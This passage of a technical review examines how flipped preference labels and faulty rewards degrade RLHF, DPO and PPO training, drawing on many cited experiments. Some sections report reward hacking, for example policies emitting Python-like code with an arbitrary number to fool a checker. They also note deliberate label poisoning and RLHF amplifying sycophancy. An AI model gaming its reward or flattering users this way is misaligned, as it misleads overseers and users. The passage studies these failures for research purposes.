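Later work has examined which errors make the gold reward fall. In the simplest account, the proxy reward is the sum of the gold reward and an independent error, both normally distributed. Choosing answers with high proxy rewards then also selects for errors that inflate the reward. If the errors vary as much as the gold reward does, each point gained on the proxy raises the gold reward by half a point on average. The gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls, so a decline requires errors of another kind, such as a few badly overrated answers.

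On the same assumptions, pairwise accuracy would determine how far the gold reward lags. If the errors varied as much as the gold reward, accuracy would be 75%. Wen and colleagues derived the predictions of such a model and compared them with trained reward models. Reward models with similar accuracy behaved quite differently under optimisation, which suggests that their errors were not evenly spread.

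### Noise that averages out and errors that stay

Some experiments add noise during reinforcement learning instead of flipping preference labels beforehand. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, but each time an answer is scored, its reward has an independent 40% chance of being reversed. Right answers then earn 0.6 on average and wrong ones 0.4. The gap of 0.2 is about three standard errors after 100 scorings of each kind and about 29 after 10,000, so the policy can still learn which answers are right.

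Flipped preference labels partly cancel out while the reward model is learning. Any error that remains when its training ends stays fixed throughout the policy's training. If the reward model scores a bad answer at 2, it will give that answer a 2 every time.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives how fresh noise affects GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, it changes at the rate

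dp/dt = −η · (J / σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate, σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards, and J is the share of right answers rewarded minus the share of wrong answers rewarded. If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer. If it is zero the policy drifts, and if it is negative wrong answers take over. For rewards reversed at rate ε, J is 1 − 2ε, the factor by which random flips reduce a dataset's surplus of right labels.

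Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment of this type in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with PPO on 57,000 maths problems. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 test problems rose from 5% to a peak of 75.85% with correct rewards, and to 72.02% when 40% of the rewards were reversed. With 50% reversed, training collapsed.

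In this experiment, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for whole questions rather than individual answers, so all four answers to an affected question received the wrong reward. The policy could still average over questions, 60% of which had correct rewards. The published curves cover 150 steps of 128 questions, about a third of the dataset, so the policy was probably trained on each question no more than once. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when a question is repeated with the wrong reward each time.

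What Qwen had already learned may also explain part of this tolerance. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that models coped with noisy rewards on tasks they were already suited to but gained little from them on other tasks. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiment when rewards were reversed for only 30% of questions.

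Fresh noise can also do lasting harm. Gupta and Joshi report that when El Mansouri and colleagues (2025) reversed rewards independently, performance fell by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The training used a fixed number of passes and a KL penalty, but omitted the clipping that normally limits the size of each update. Restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test, so part of the loss came from the set-up.

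The KL penalty probably explains some of the rest, because averaging removes the randomness of the noise but doesn't restore the gap between the average rewards for right and wrong answers. If a policy answers correctly 5% of the time and β = 0.1, correct rewards would raise its accuracy to 99.9% at the optimum. With 40% of the rewards reversed, the gap shrinks to 0.2, which multiplies the odds of a right answer by only e² = 7.4 and raises accuracy to 28%. Lv and colleagues used no KL penalty, so this limit didn't apply to their policy.

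Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random noise with systematic errors. They trained models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to add and subtract decimals, using a checker whose mistakes they controlled. Moderate random noise delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. When the checker rejected correct answers in one common format, the model learned to avoid that format and reached a similar score.

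Accuracy was much worse when the checker accepted wrong answers that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report that it stalled at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when the word was "python", compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. It fell so far with "python" because the policy learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number. Even a checker that at first accepted very few wrong answers could cause a collapse, so the initial error rate was a poor predictor of the damage.

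The difference in effect between rejecting good answers and accepting bad ones is consistent with the formula for the best policy. If the reward model underrates one phrasing of a good answer, this removes at most that phrasing's probability, and other phrasings can replace it. But a bad answer that the reward model overrates can grow from 1% of the output to most of it.

Lv and colleagues also tested a fixed error in a separate run, where they rewarded phrases such as "First I need to" regardless of whether the answer was right. Much like the proxy reward in the table, this reward helped early in training and did harm later. Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21%, then declined as the policy kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space for an answer.

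An error can also stay the same each time a prompt is used but follow no pattern across prompts. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced the correct answer to some of 2,048 training prompts with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems even when almost all the training answers were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems, and seem to have overfitted to the wrong answers.

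A reward model trained on randomly flipped labels probably falls between these cases. A memorised flip is a fixed error on one prompt, while an excessive weight on length is more like the checker's preferred word, because the policy can exploit it on every prompt. It is uncertain how closely this comparison holds, since none of these experiments passes flipped preference labels through a reward model. The experiments still suggest that reversing rewards during training is a poor test of what reversed preference labels would do.

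### Why accuracy does not settle the result

Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure how much a rare error will affect the policy or how far apart the scores are, and the rice example shows that both matter at β = 0.25. The reward model that overrates the bad answer correctly orders 95% of pairs of different-quality answers drawn from the starting policy, because few pairs contain that answer. The policy tuned on its scores still gives bad answers 64% of the time. A reward model that scored the three kinds of answer 0.1, 0 and −0.1 would order every pair correctly but raise the share of good answers only from 30% to 39%.

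Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a policy learns slowly when the reward model's scores for its answers are too close together. They measure this closeness by reward variance, the variance of the scores over the answers that the policy writes to a prompt. They prove that, however accurate the reward model is, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Halving every difference between scores cuts the variance to a quarter and so raises this minimum time by about 60%.

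To test this, Razin and colleagues tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with several reward models. One was perfectly accurate because it was the gold reward with its scores squeezed together. Tuning with it raised the gold reward more slowly than tuning with reward models that ordered only 59 to 66% of the policy's own answers correctly. Across all the rewards they tried, the gain in gold reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on those answers. The researchers built the squeezed model to show this effect, and it accounts for some of the negative correlation. The average of accuracy and variance predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94, so accuracy still mattered. In longer runs, the gold reward levelled off sooner under an imperfect reward model and could decline.

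Razin and colleagues rescaled all the reward models to a common range, which cancels any shrinkage in margins that is the same for every pair. Random label flips shrink margins unevenly, so rescaling corrects only part of their effect.

Wen and colleagues' experiment bears more directly on wrong labels, because they flipped labels to produce their reward models. They trained ten from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the gain from optimising the proxy with the gain from optimising the gold reward directly. The rank correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, so accuracy was informative but left much of the variation unexplained.

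The effect of the errors depended on which answers they involved. For best-of-N, the most informative test pairs compared a middling answer with a poor one. For PPO, they compared a very good answer with a middling one, probably because PPO pushes the policy further, so the reward model must tell good answers apart. PPO also mixed the effects of different prompts. Results on maths prompts correlated less with accuracy on maths pairs (0.15) than with accuracy on safety pairs (0.31).

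The two studies differ on whether to test a reward model on the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on other models' answers but low accuracy on the policy's own trained the policy poorly. Wen and colleagues found no consistent advantage in testing on the policy's own answers. The reward models in Wen and colleagues' study differed only in their training labels, whereas Razin and colleagues varied which answers the reward models had seen in training, so a gap in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar answers was more likely to appear.

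For open-ended questions, Lv and colleagues compared reward models with accuracies of 85%, 75% and 65%. The policy trained with the 85% model beat the one trained with the 75% model by a net 4% of comparisons, and the one trained with the 65% model by a net 25%. GPT-4o judged responses to only 200 prompts, so the 4% lead could easily be chance. The variance of the reward models' scores fell along with accuracy, from 0.194 to 0.116 and 0.067, and the researchers couldn't separate the effects of variance and accuracy.

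Shang and colleagues tried to improve the accuracy measure by ignoring mistakes unlikely to affect training. If a reward model ranks a worse answer above a better one but scores the worse answer below the policy's average, the revised measure does not count the mistake, because training will usually make that answer less likely anyway. They tuned four language models of up to 3 billion parameters with 13 reward models each, and the revised measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4, so estimating the damage from wrong labels still requires tuning a policy and checking its outputs.

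## How much worse are the outputs at a given share of wrong labels?

In one set of DPO tests, randomly flipping 20% of the preference labels lowered the policy's win rate by 1.5 to 12.5 points, depending on the task. Flipping 30% lowered a PPO-tuned policy's win rate by 26 points. All the policies in these experiments had 8 billion parameters or fewer. There is very little evidence on shares of wrong labels below 10%, apart from a DPO curve that starts at 5%.

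### PPO

Zhang and colleagues trained two reward models of 3 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, one with the original labels and one with 30% of them flipped, and used PPO to tune a policy with each. On helpfulness prompts, the first policy had a win rate of 74.3% and the second 48.7%. The opponent was probably the language model before preference tuning, as in the researchers' other tests, since the two rates add up to more than 100% and so can't come from a contest between the two policies. If so, and if ties count as half a win, PPO with the noisy reward model didn't improve the model's responses to these prompts.

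The researchers also scored the answers during training with a gold reward model, a 6.9-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project. The gold score rose steadily under the reward model with the original labels but fell late in training under the noisy one, so the gap would probably have been smaller if training had stopped earlier. The policy with the noisy reward model also moved further from its starting point in KL divergence. Shrunken margins alone should have kept it closer, so it was probably moving towards answers that the reward model overrated.

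The direction of this result is more certain than its size. If GPT-4 judged 300 prompts, as in the paper's other tests, the standard error of the 26-point gap is about 4 points, so the choice of prompts can't explain the gap. But in another PPO comparison in the paper, described as having the same set-up, the policy tuned on the full dataset without added flips won 32.0% of comparisons, tied 43.0% and lost 25.0%. With ties counted as half, its win rate was 53.5%, far below the starting figure of 74.3% in the first comparison. A different opponent might account for the difference, but the paper doesn't explain it.

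Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, found that flipping preference labels makes overoptimisation worse. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model to label 20,000 preference pairs, then flipped 25% of the labels. They trained several kinds of reward model on these labels and used them to tune a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy with PPO. Most of the gold scores showed more overoptimisation than without the flips. The researchers published the scores as curves and gave no figures for the drop in gold score.

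The small dataset probably made the flips more harmful. Flipping 25% of the labels (ε = 0.25) scales the information on near ties by (1 − 2ε)², so 20,000 pairs hold about as much of it as 5,000 clean pairs. Flips weren't the only problem, however. With the ordinary reward models, the gold score began to fall early in PPO even when all the labels were right. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) name reward models' tendency to rely on shortcuts such as length and style as a second cause that works together with noisy labels.

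### Best-of-N

Yang and colleagues also ran the 25% test with best-of-N and again saw more overoptimisation. Wu had a small language model, Gemma-3n-E4B, write 64 answers to each of 200 HH-RLHF prompts. Reward models trained with several different flip rates then picked the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 answers. A reward model trained without added flips served as the gold standard.

When the selecting model had no added flips either, the selected answer's gold score was 0.335 higher than a random answer's. This gain shrank as the flip rate rose and was effectively zero at 50%, although the proxy score still increased with N.

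Wu plots the gains at 10% and 20% without listing them, but how often the reward models disagree gives a rough estimate. Suppose the proxy and gold scores are jointly normal with correlation ρ. The two models then order a pair differently with probability arccos(ρ) / π, and choosing by the proxy score achieves ρ times the gain of choosing by the gold score. Wu's models trained with 10% flips disagreed with the model trained without flips on 11.3% of test pairs, which gives a correlation of 0.94 and a gain of about 0.31. With 30% flips, they disagreed on 20.4%, which gives a correlation of 0.80 and a gain of about 0.27. The gain at 20% flips should lie between these two gains.

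By this estimate, flipping 10% of the labels would reduce the gain by about 6%, and some of that reduction may be ordinary variation between training runs. The method is somewhat optimistic, since it predicts a gain of 0.07 when 50% of the labels are flipped, where Wu found almost none. It also applies disagreement measured on pairs from the HH-RLHF test set to answers that Gemma wrote.

Even the full gain of 0.335 is modest. If these are raw reward scores, a gain of that size means the selected answer would beat a random one only about 58% of the time under the gold model.

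The gold standard is itself flawed because it was trained on HH-RLHF, which already contained errors. If it overrates long answers, this test won't penalize a proxy that does the same. A proxy that disagrees with the gold standard scores lower even when it selects the better answer. The experiment therefore measures how far the flips move selection away from the answers a model trained on the original labels would select, and people might judge those selections differently.

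### DPO

Gao and colleagues measured DPO at noise rates from 5% to 50%, in steps of 5 points. A T5 model with 770 million parameters generated eight answers to each prompt, and the researchers grouped these into four pairs. The 11-billion-parameter gold reward model that supplied the right labels also compared the tuned policy's answers with the untuned model's. The researchers used two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in a dialogue, and repeated the experiments 5 to 10 times with different random seeds.

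Below 30% noise, adding 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, it could lower the win rate by 20 to 30 points. The tuned policy won more than half of its comparisons at 45% noise and fewer than half at 50%.

The benefit at 45% wrong labels is less surprising given the amount of data. If the researchers used all 93,000 training entries for the summarising task, they had about 370,000 pairs. With 45% of the labels flipped, those pairs carry about as much information as 3,700 correctly labelled ones, which may be enough for a small improvement.

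Gao and colleagues' abstract mentions only the steepest part of this curve, where 10 more points of noise can lower the win rate by 30 points. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) repeats the figure without saying that it applies only to very noisy data. For a dataset with 10 or 20% wrong labels, the figure overstates the effect of further errors at least threefold.

Zhang and colleagues tested DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using HH-RLHF as the preference data. GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with those from the model before DPO. The table shows the win rates, counting each tie as half a win.

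| Task | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 86.0% | 83.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | 71.0% | 69.5% | 76.0% |
| Summarising | 68.5% | 56.0% | 46.5% |

With 300 prompts, the standard errors of the drops in helpfulness and harmlessness at 20% wrong labels are about 2.5 and 3.5 points, so the true losses could be zero or as large as 7 or 8 points. The 12.5-point drop on summarising is about four standard errors, which is much too large to be chance.

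The rise in harmlessness at 40% may be an error in which ties and losses were swapped, and it can't be a benefit of wrong labels. Wins fell slightly, from 63% to 61%, but ties rose from 13% to 30% and losses fell from 24% to 9%. Swapping the ties and losses back would give a score of 65.5%, in line with a gradual decline.

It is unclear why summarising declined so much more. Zhang and colleagues name only HH-RLHF as preference data for tuning policies, so the model may never have trained on comparisons of summaries. Any improvement in summarising would then have to come from training on dialogue, and flipping labels may weaken this transfer before it weakens gains in dialogue.

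Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, tested a larger model, Mistral-7B. They flipped 20% of the labels in UltraFeedback at random and tuned the model with SimPO, a relative of DPO that doesn't compare the policy with a starting model. They scored the outputs on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to compare answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo and corrects for the advantage of longer answers. The untuned model scored 17.1%. Tuning raised the score to 32.1% with the original labels, but only to 25.1% with 20% of them flipped.

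The flips removed almost half of the gain from tuning. Random variation is unlikely to explain this, because three further SimPO runs with the original labels averaged 31.4%, with a spread of about 1.4 points.

Xu and colleagues report the largest losses, but they chose which labels to flip using features of each pair, such as the lengths of the answers, rather than at random. Without flips, a Pythia model of 1 billion parameters tuned with DPO on the HH_Golden dataset had a win rate of 87.0% against the untuned model, with DeepSeek-V3 as judge. The win rate fell to 34.1% with 10% of labels flipped and to 30.0% with 20%, so DPO had made the model worse.

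With 10% of the labels flipped, the same policy's implicit reward still ordered 93.5% of test pairs correctly. HH_Golden's pairs are easy to order because the chosen and rejected answers differ in obvious ways. These differences may also make it easy for a policy to learn the style of the rejected answers from a few flips.

Xu and colleagues' results on UltraFeedback are less extreme and harder to interpret. The win rate fell from 67.0% without flips to 60.1% at 10% and 56.4% at 20%, then rose to 64.7% at 30%, while accuracy fell at every step. The run without flips also used 61,100 training pairs, while the others used 42,400, after the researchers had removed pairs with similar scores. They tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model only at 20% and 40%. Going from 20% to 40% flips lowered the win rate by 6.8 points for Llama and 10.4 for Mistral.

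### Is DPO more exposed than a separate reward model?

Zhang and colleagues' results seem to favour DPO. On helpfulness, DPO lost 7.5 points with 40% of labels flipped, while PPO lost 26 points with only 30% flipped. Both tests used the same dataset and models of about the same size, but they were not otherwise matched, and the PPO figures have the unexplained starting point described above. DPO also did much worse on summarising, where it lost 22 points with 40% of labels flipped.

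In theory, wrong labels should affect both methods equally, because both are based on the same objective. With unlimited data, the same β, training to convergence and a model that can represent the scores exactly, the two methods should produce the same policy, whether or not some labels are flipped.

Real training doesn't go that far, and the methods then differ. PPO can find new answers that the reward model scores too highly, whereas DPO doesn't search for them. But DPO doesn't directly control the probabilities of texts outside the labelled pairs. A long PPO run is therefore probably riskier than DPO when labels are noisy, though the only evidence for this from flipped labels is Zhang and colleagues' unmatched comparison.

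None of these studies compares the two methods fairly. A fair test would start both methods from the same model and use the same preference pairs, flipped labels and judge. It would also compare the policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model, since a policy that has moved further has had more opportunity to pick up the reward model's errors. Zhang and colleagues could make their comparison much fairer by running their PPO test with 20% and 40% of labels flipped and judging it the same way as their DPO test.

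### Why the results differ so much

The same flip rate can produce different shares of wrong labels in different experiments. Gao and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both flipped a gold model's labels, while the HH-RLHF experiments flipped labels that already contained errors. If 25% of the HH-RLHF labels were already wrong, the 30% flips in the PPO test bring the total to 40%, where Gao and colleagues' curve becomes steep. With Wu's lower estimate of 10 to 15%, the total is 34 to 36%.

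Baseline noise could therefore help explain why PPO lost so much at 30%. It doesn't explain the small DPO losses on the same dataset, because 40% added flips would bring the total to 45%, where performance would fall sharply on Gao and colleagues' curve. Existing errors can also make the measured loss too small, because the policy trained without added flips is already worse than one trained on correct labels would be.

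How much worse the outputs get also depends on how hard the experimenters optimise. The KL divergence of best-of-N from ordinary sampling is usually taken as log N − (N − 1) / N, which is 3.2 for 64 answers. In Yang and colleagues' tests without flipped labels, the gold scores for some ordinary reward models levelled off or fell only beyond a divergence of 4, which takes about 150 answers. Wu's test stopped short of that, so Wu could have missed a later decline. PPO can move a policy much further than best-of-64, and Zhang and colleagues saw the gold score fall only late in training.

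β plays a similar role in DPO, but Gao and colleagues set it to 0.5 and Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.1, and the two studies also used different models and data. When Gao and colleagues raised β in their own experiment, the damage from noise generally did not shrink. This makes sense if flipped labels mainly reduce reward margins, because a higher β makes the policy respond even less to the margins that remain.

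The measured loss also depends on the judge. When the gold model both supplies the labels and judges the answers, every wrong label is wrong by the judge's standard. GPT-4, when used as the judge, applies a different standard and makes mistakes. Random mistakes by a judge shrink differences in win rate, just as wrong test labels shrink differences in accuracy. If 20% of the verdicts are wrong at random, a true loss of 10 points in win rate appears as 6.

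A weak opponent can also make losses look small. Once a policy wins 86% of comparisons, it has to become considerably worse before the win rate moves much. The Bradley–Terry formula corrects for this by converting win rates to margins. In Zhang and colleagues' results, flipping 20% of labels lowers the margin by 0.19 for helpfulness and 0.54 for summarising. The summarising loss is almost three times the helpfulness loss, compared with five times in percentage points, so the weak opponent explains only part of the difference between the tasks.

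### From 1% to 5%

The lowest noise rate in these tests of outputs is 5%, so any estimate for a lower rate is an extrapolation. Gao and colleagues tested the 5% rate with a DPO policy of 770 million parameters, and they show the result only on a graph. Wu's best-of-N test starts at 10%, and the PPO tests use 25% and 30%.

Drawing a straight line from zero to each measured loss gives the following estimates for random flips.

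| Result used | Measured loss | Implied loss at 5% | Implied loss at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness (Zhang and colleagues) | 2.5 points at 20% | 0.6 points | 0.1 points |
| SimPO, AlpacaEval 2 (Cho and colleagues) | 7.0 points at 20% | 1.7 points | 0.3 points |
| DPO, summarising (Zhang and colleagues) | 12.5 points at 20% | 3.1 points | 0.6 points |
| PPO, helpfulness (Zhang and colleagues) | 25.6 points at 30% | 4.3 points | 0.9 points |

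Gao and colleagues found that, for noise below 30%, win rate fell by less than one point for each point of noise. This suggests similar limits on the loss, of 5 points at 5% noise and 1 point at 1% noise. If outputs worsen slowly at first and faster later, as in their experiment, the true losses at low noise are smaller than a straight line suggests.

The estimates are least reliable for PPO, because the damage from an overrated answer may not be proportional to the flip rate. An average win rate could also hide much worse outputs on a few prompts.

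Measuring a 1-point loss directly would take a much larger experiment than any of these. With win rates near 80%, reducing the standard error of the difference between two policies to half a point takes about 12,800 prompts per policy. Results also vary between training runs, and if they vary as much as in Cho and colleagues' SimPO runs, the same precision would take about 15 runs with flipped labels and 15 without.

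## Are some wrong labels more harmful than others?

Wrong labels do the most harm when they consistently favour the same kind of answer, such as shorter answers or ones that agree with the user. Random errors push the reward model in opposite directions and partly cancel out. In one DPO experiment, flipping 20% of the labels at random lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, while flipping 20% in favour of shorter answers lowered it by 9 points. It is less clear whether errors do more harm when the two answers are close in quality than when one is clearly better, because the main experiment on that question is hard to interpret.

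### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Suppose annotators compare 10,000 pairs of equally good answers, one long and one short, and pick the long answer in half of them. These labels don't train the reward model to score either length higher. Flipping 10% of the labels at random changes about 500 from long to short and about 500 from short to long. The two counts typically differ by about 30, which gives one length a lead of only 0.01 in the reward model's score.

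Now suppose all 1,000 flips change the preferred answer from the shorter one to the longer one. The longer answer then wins 6,000 of the 10,000 pairs, and the reward model learns a margin of log(6,000 / 4,000) = 0.41 in its favor. The model now rewards length, although no annotator followed that rule.

| Flip rate | Typical margin, random flips | Margin, all flips favour long answers | Long answers after tuning in the second case |
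|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004 | 0.04 | 60% |
| 5% | 0.009 | 0.20 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.012 | 0.41 | 98% |
| 20% | 0.016 | 0.85 | almost 100% |

The last column gives the best policy under a KL penalty, with β = 0.1 and a starting policy that writes long answers half the time. Real training runs may not reach that policy, but flipping even 1% of labels can matter if all the flips favour the same feature.

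More data helps only against random flips. With a million pairs, flipping 10% of the labels at random would typically leave a margin of about 0.001, but flipping the same share in one direction would still leave a margin of 0.41.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies this reasoning to errors caused by raters' state while they work. Raters who share working conditions may lean the same way on the same kinds of prompt. In the paper's hypothetical example, the chance of preferring one answer rises from 50% to 53%, which adds 0.12 to the margin. At β = 0.1, that would eventually raise the favoured kind of answer from half of the outputs to 77%.

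A consistent error can be harmless if it doesn't reverse preferences or favour some feature of the text. For example, shifting HelpSteer2's labels by one level had no clear effect on the accuracy of Afsharrad and colleagues' reward model.

The damage from their random replacements varied by subject. When the share of replaced labels rose from 25% to 50%, accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs fell only from 88.5% to 87.8%, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 72.2% to 61.9%. The researchers suggest that safety preferences give a clearer signal. But with 75% of the labels replaced, accuracy on reasoning rose back to 72.4% and accuracy on safety fell to 74.3%, so the difference between subjects may be partly due to chance.

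### Three kinds of noise without a direction

Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of noise in their DPO experiments. The first flips each pair's label with the same probability. The second, which they call stochastic noise, makes a wrong label more likely the closer the two answers are in gold reward, like the uncertain labels that Im and Li analysed. The third adds a separate normally distributed error to each answer's gold reward and labels the answer with the higher total as preferred.

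The researchers tuned each kind of noise to produce the same overall flip rate, but the pairs most likely to flip differed greatly between kinds. The table gives the chance of a flip on their dialogue task at 20% noise, calculated from the published settings.

| Gap in gold reward | Random | Stochastic | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 45% | 47% |
| 2 | 20% | 2% | 6% |

At equal flip rates, the win rates of the tuned policies did not differ significantly between the three types of noise. Gao and colleagues conclude that the damage depends on the rate of noise, not its type. This conclusion is too broad, because none of the three types favours a feature such as length or flips any pair more than half the time. Each pair's label is therefore still more likely to be right than wrong. A modest difference could also fall within their error bars.

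A larger test also suggests that errors on close pairs can average out. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which errs most often on close pairs. Sampling reversed 33.6% of the labels, and the labels stayed fixed throughout training. Performance still followed the same square-root-logarithmic trend as with noiseless labels, though slightly less closely. The researchers suspect the noise needs more comparisons to average out.

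### Wu's swaps of close and clear-cut pairs

One experiment seems to contradict these results. Wu had found that language models acting as judges were more likely to accept a false report of their own choice when their first preference was weak, which suggested that label errors might concentrate on close pairs. Wu therefore flipped 30% of HH-RLHF's labels, either on the pairs with the smallest reward margins or on those with the largest.

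Flipping the smallest-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both DeBERTa and Gemma, while flipping the largest-margin pairs left it largely intact. DeBERTa's preferences differed from those of the model trained without flips on 40% of test pairs after smallest-margin flips, 23% after largest-margin flips, and 20.4% after random flips at the same rate.

Part of the conflict could come from how many labels each study flipped within a group. Gao and colleagues' noise flips close pairs at most half the time, but Wu flipped every label in the chosen group. Flipping them all consistently trains the reward model toward the opposite of the original labels, and leaves no similar, unflipped pairs in the group to correct the error.

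A more serious problem is that Wu doesn't say which model produced the scores in this experiment, or whether the groups were based on signed or absolute margins. A signed margin is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, so it is negative when the scoring model disagrees with the label. An absolute margin is the size of the gap, whichever answer scores higher. Wu's general definition of the reward margin is signed, but this experiment may have used absolute margins.

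The choice between signed and absolute margins changes what the experiment tests. If the scoring model agrees with 67% of the labels, which is about DeBERTa's test accuracy without added flips, the 30% of pairs with the lowest signed margins are ones where the model disagrees with the label. Flipping them brings the labels into line with the model. The 30% with the lowest absolute margins are near ties. The second row of the table uses assumed agreement rates of 53% on near ties, 64% in the middle group and 85% on the pairs with the largest gaps.

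| Type of margin | Agreement after flipping the smallest 30% | Agreement after flipping the largest 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 97% | 37% |
| Absolute | 65% | 46% |

With either type, flipping the largest margins should do much more damage, because it reverses the labels that best support the model's ranking. Wu reports the opposite. If the two groups had been swapped by mistake, absolute margins would produce roughly the published pattern, but the description of the method gives no sign of a swap. Scores from an unrelated model wouldn't explain the result either, since both groups should then behave much like random flips.

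Wang and colleagues (2024) improved a reward model by reversing its lowest-strength labels, which fits the table's row for signed margins and makes Wu's result harder to explain. Wu's experiment is therefore weak evidence that errors on close pairs are especially harmful. Counting how often the scoring model agreed with the original labels in each group would show which type of margin Wu used. In the lowest group, it would agree with almost none of the labels if the margins were signed and about half if they were absolute.

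### Flips that depend on length

The evidence is clearer for errors that favour a visible feature. Cho and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They flipped labels either at random or by answer length, with the length-based flips making the data increasingly favour shorter answers. The table gives accuracy on test pairs for DPO and two variants. Dr. DPO is designed for noisy labels, and GAPO, the researchers' own method, gives less weight to pairs whose margin shrinks most when the model changes slightly.

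| Method | Flips | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Random | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| DPO | By length | 63.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| Dr. DPO | Random | 66.2% | 65.4% | 64.2% | 62.7% | 58.8% |
| Dr. DPO | By length | 66.2% | 62.1% | 49.2% | 48.3% | 44.9% |
| GAPO | Random | 66.8% | 65.6% | 64.9% | 62.8% | 59.8% |
| GAPO | By length | 66.8% | 63.3% | 58.3% | 56.6% | 52.0% |

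Length-dependent flips did more harm than random flips in all 12 comparisons. With 20% of the labels flipped, DPO kept 97% of its lead over guessing when the flips were random, but 32% when they depended on length. The exact difference is uncertain, because Cho and colleagues give no error bars for these figures and DPO's accuracy was lower with 10% length-dependent flips than with 20%. The other two methods also lost much less at 10% than DPO did.

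With 40% of the labels flipped, Dr. DPO got more test pairs wrong than right. Random flips at that rate shouldn't cause this, since most labels would still be right, but flips that teach the model a false rule can. If longer answers originally won about half the pairs, flipping 40% of all labels to favor shorter answers would make the shorter answer win about 90% of them. A model that ranked answers only by length could then match about 90% of the training labels but do no better than guessing on the test.

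Errors can also depend on content without favouring short or long answers. Pan and colleagues argue that this is typical of preference data, because complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement. Xu and colleagues model such errors by giving each pair its own flip rate,

ε(x) = σ(w · h(x) + w₀),

where h(x) is a list of the pair's features and w gives their weights. The features include the answers' average length, the difference in their lengths, how predictable the language model finds the text, and the size of the reward margin. Swapping the two answers changes none of these, so the features can mark a pair as error-prone but can't predict which answer an error will favour. An error-prone kind of pair teaches the wrong order only if its flip rate is above one half.

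Xu and colleagues adjusted the model so that a chosen share of the pairs had a calculated rate above 0.8, then flipped the labels on all of those pairs. This reversed the labels on whole groups of similar pairs, which is harsher than ordinary disagreement about difficult prompts.

On HH_Golden, DPO's accuracy fell from 98.9% without flips to 93.5%, 83.5%, 73.3% and 58.6% with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of labels flipped. A model that learned the wrong order for every affected pair, but learned nothing else wrong, would score about 89%, 79%, 70% and 60%. DPO's scores are close to these, which suggests that it learned most of the reversal. The main experiments don't include random flips, so they don't show whether these flips are worse than random ones at the same rate.

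Xu and colleagues also mention malicious changes to annotations. Someone who chooses which labels to flip can shift a targeted behaviour by flipping a far smaller share of the labels than it would take at random.

### When raters share a bias

Labels can teach a false rule even when they correctly record what raters chose. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse one such case in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. They link raters' choices to the reward, and the reward to the tuned policy.

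Consider a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Some of the policy's answers agree with it and the rest correct it. Let p be the share that agree before tuning. If tuning reaches the best policy under a KL penalty, the share changes by

p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / Z.

Here M₁ is the average of exp(r / β) over the agreeing answers, M₀ is the same average over the correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement increases exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. If 20% of answers agree before tuning and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one, tuning with β = 0.5 raises the share of agreeing answers to 40%. The change is small when p is close to 0 or 1, so tuning adds little sycophancy to a policy that almost always corrects the user.

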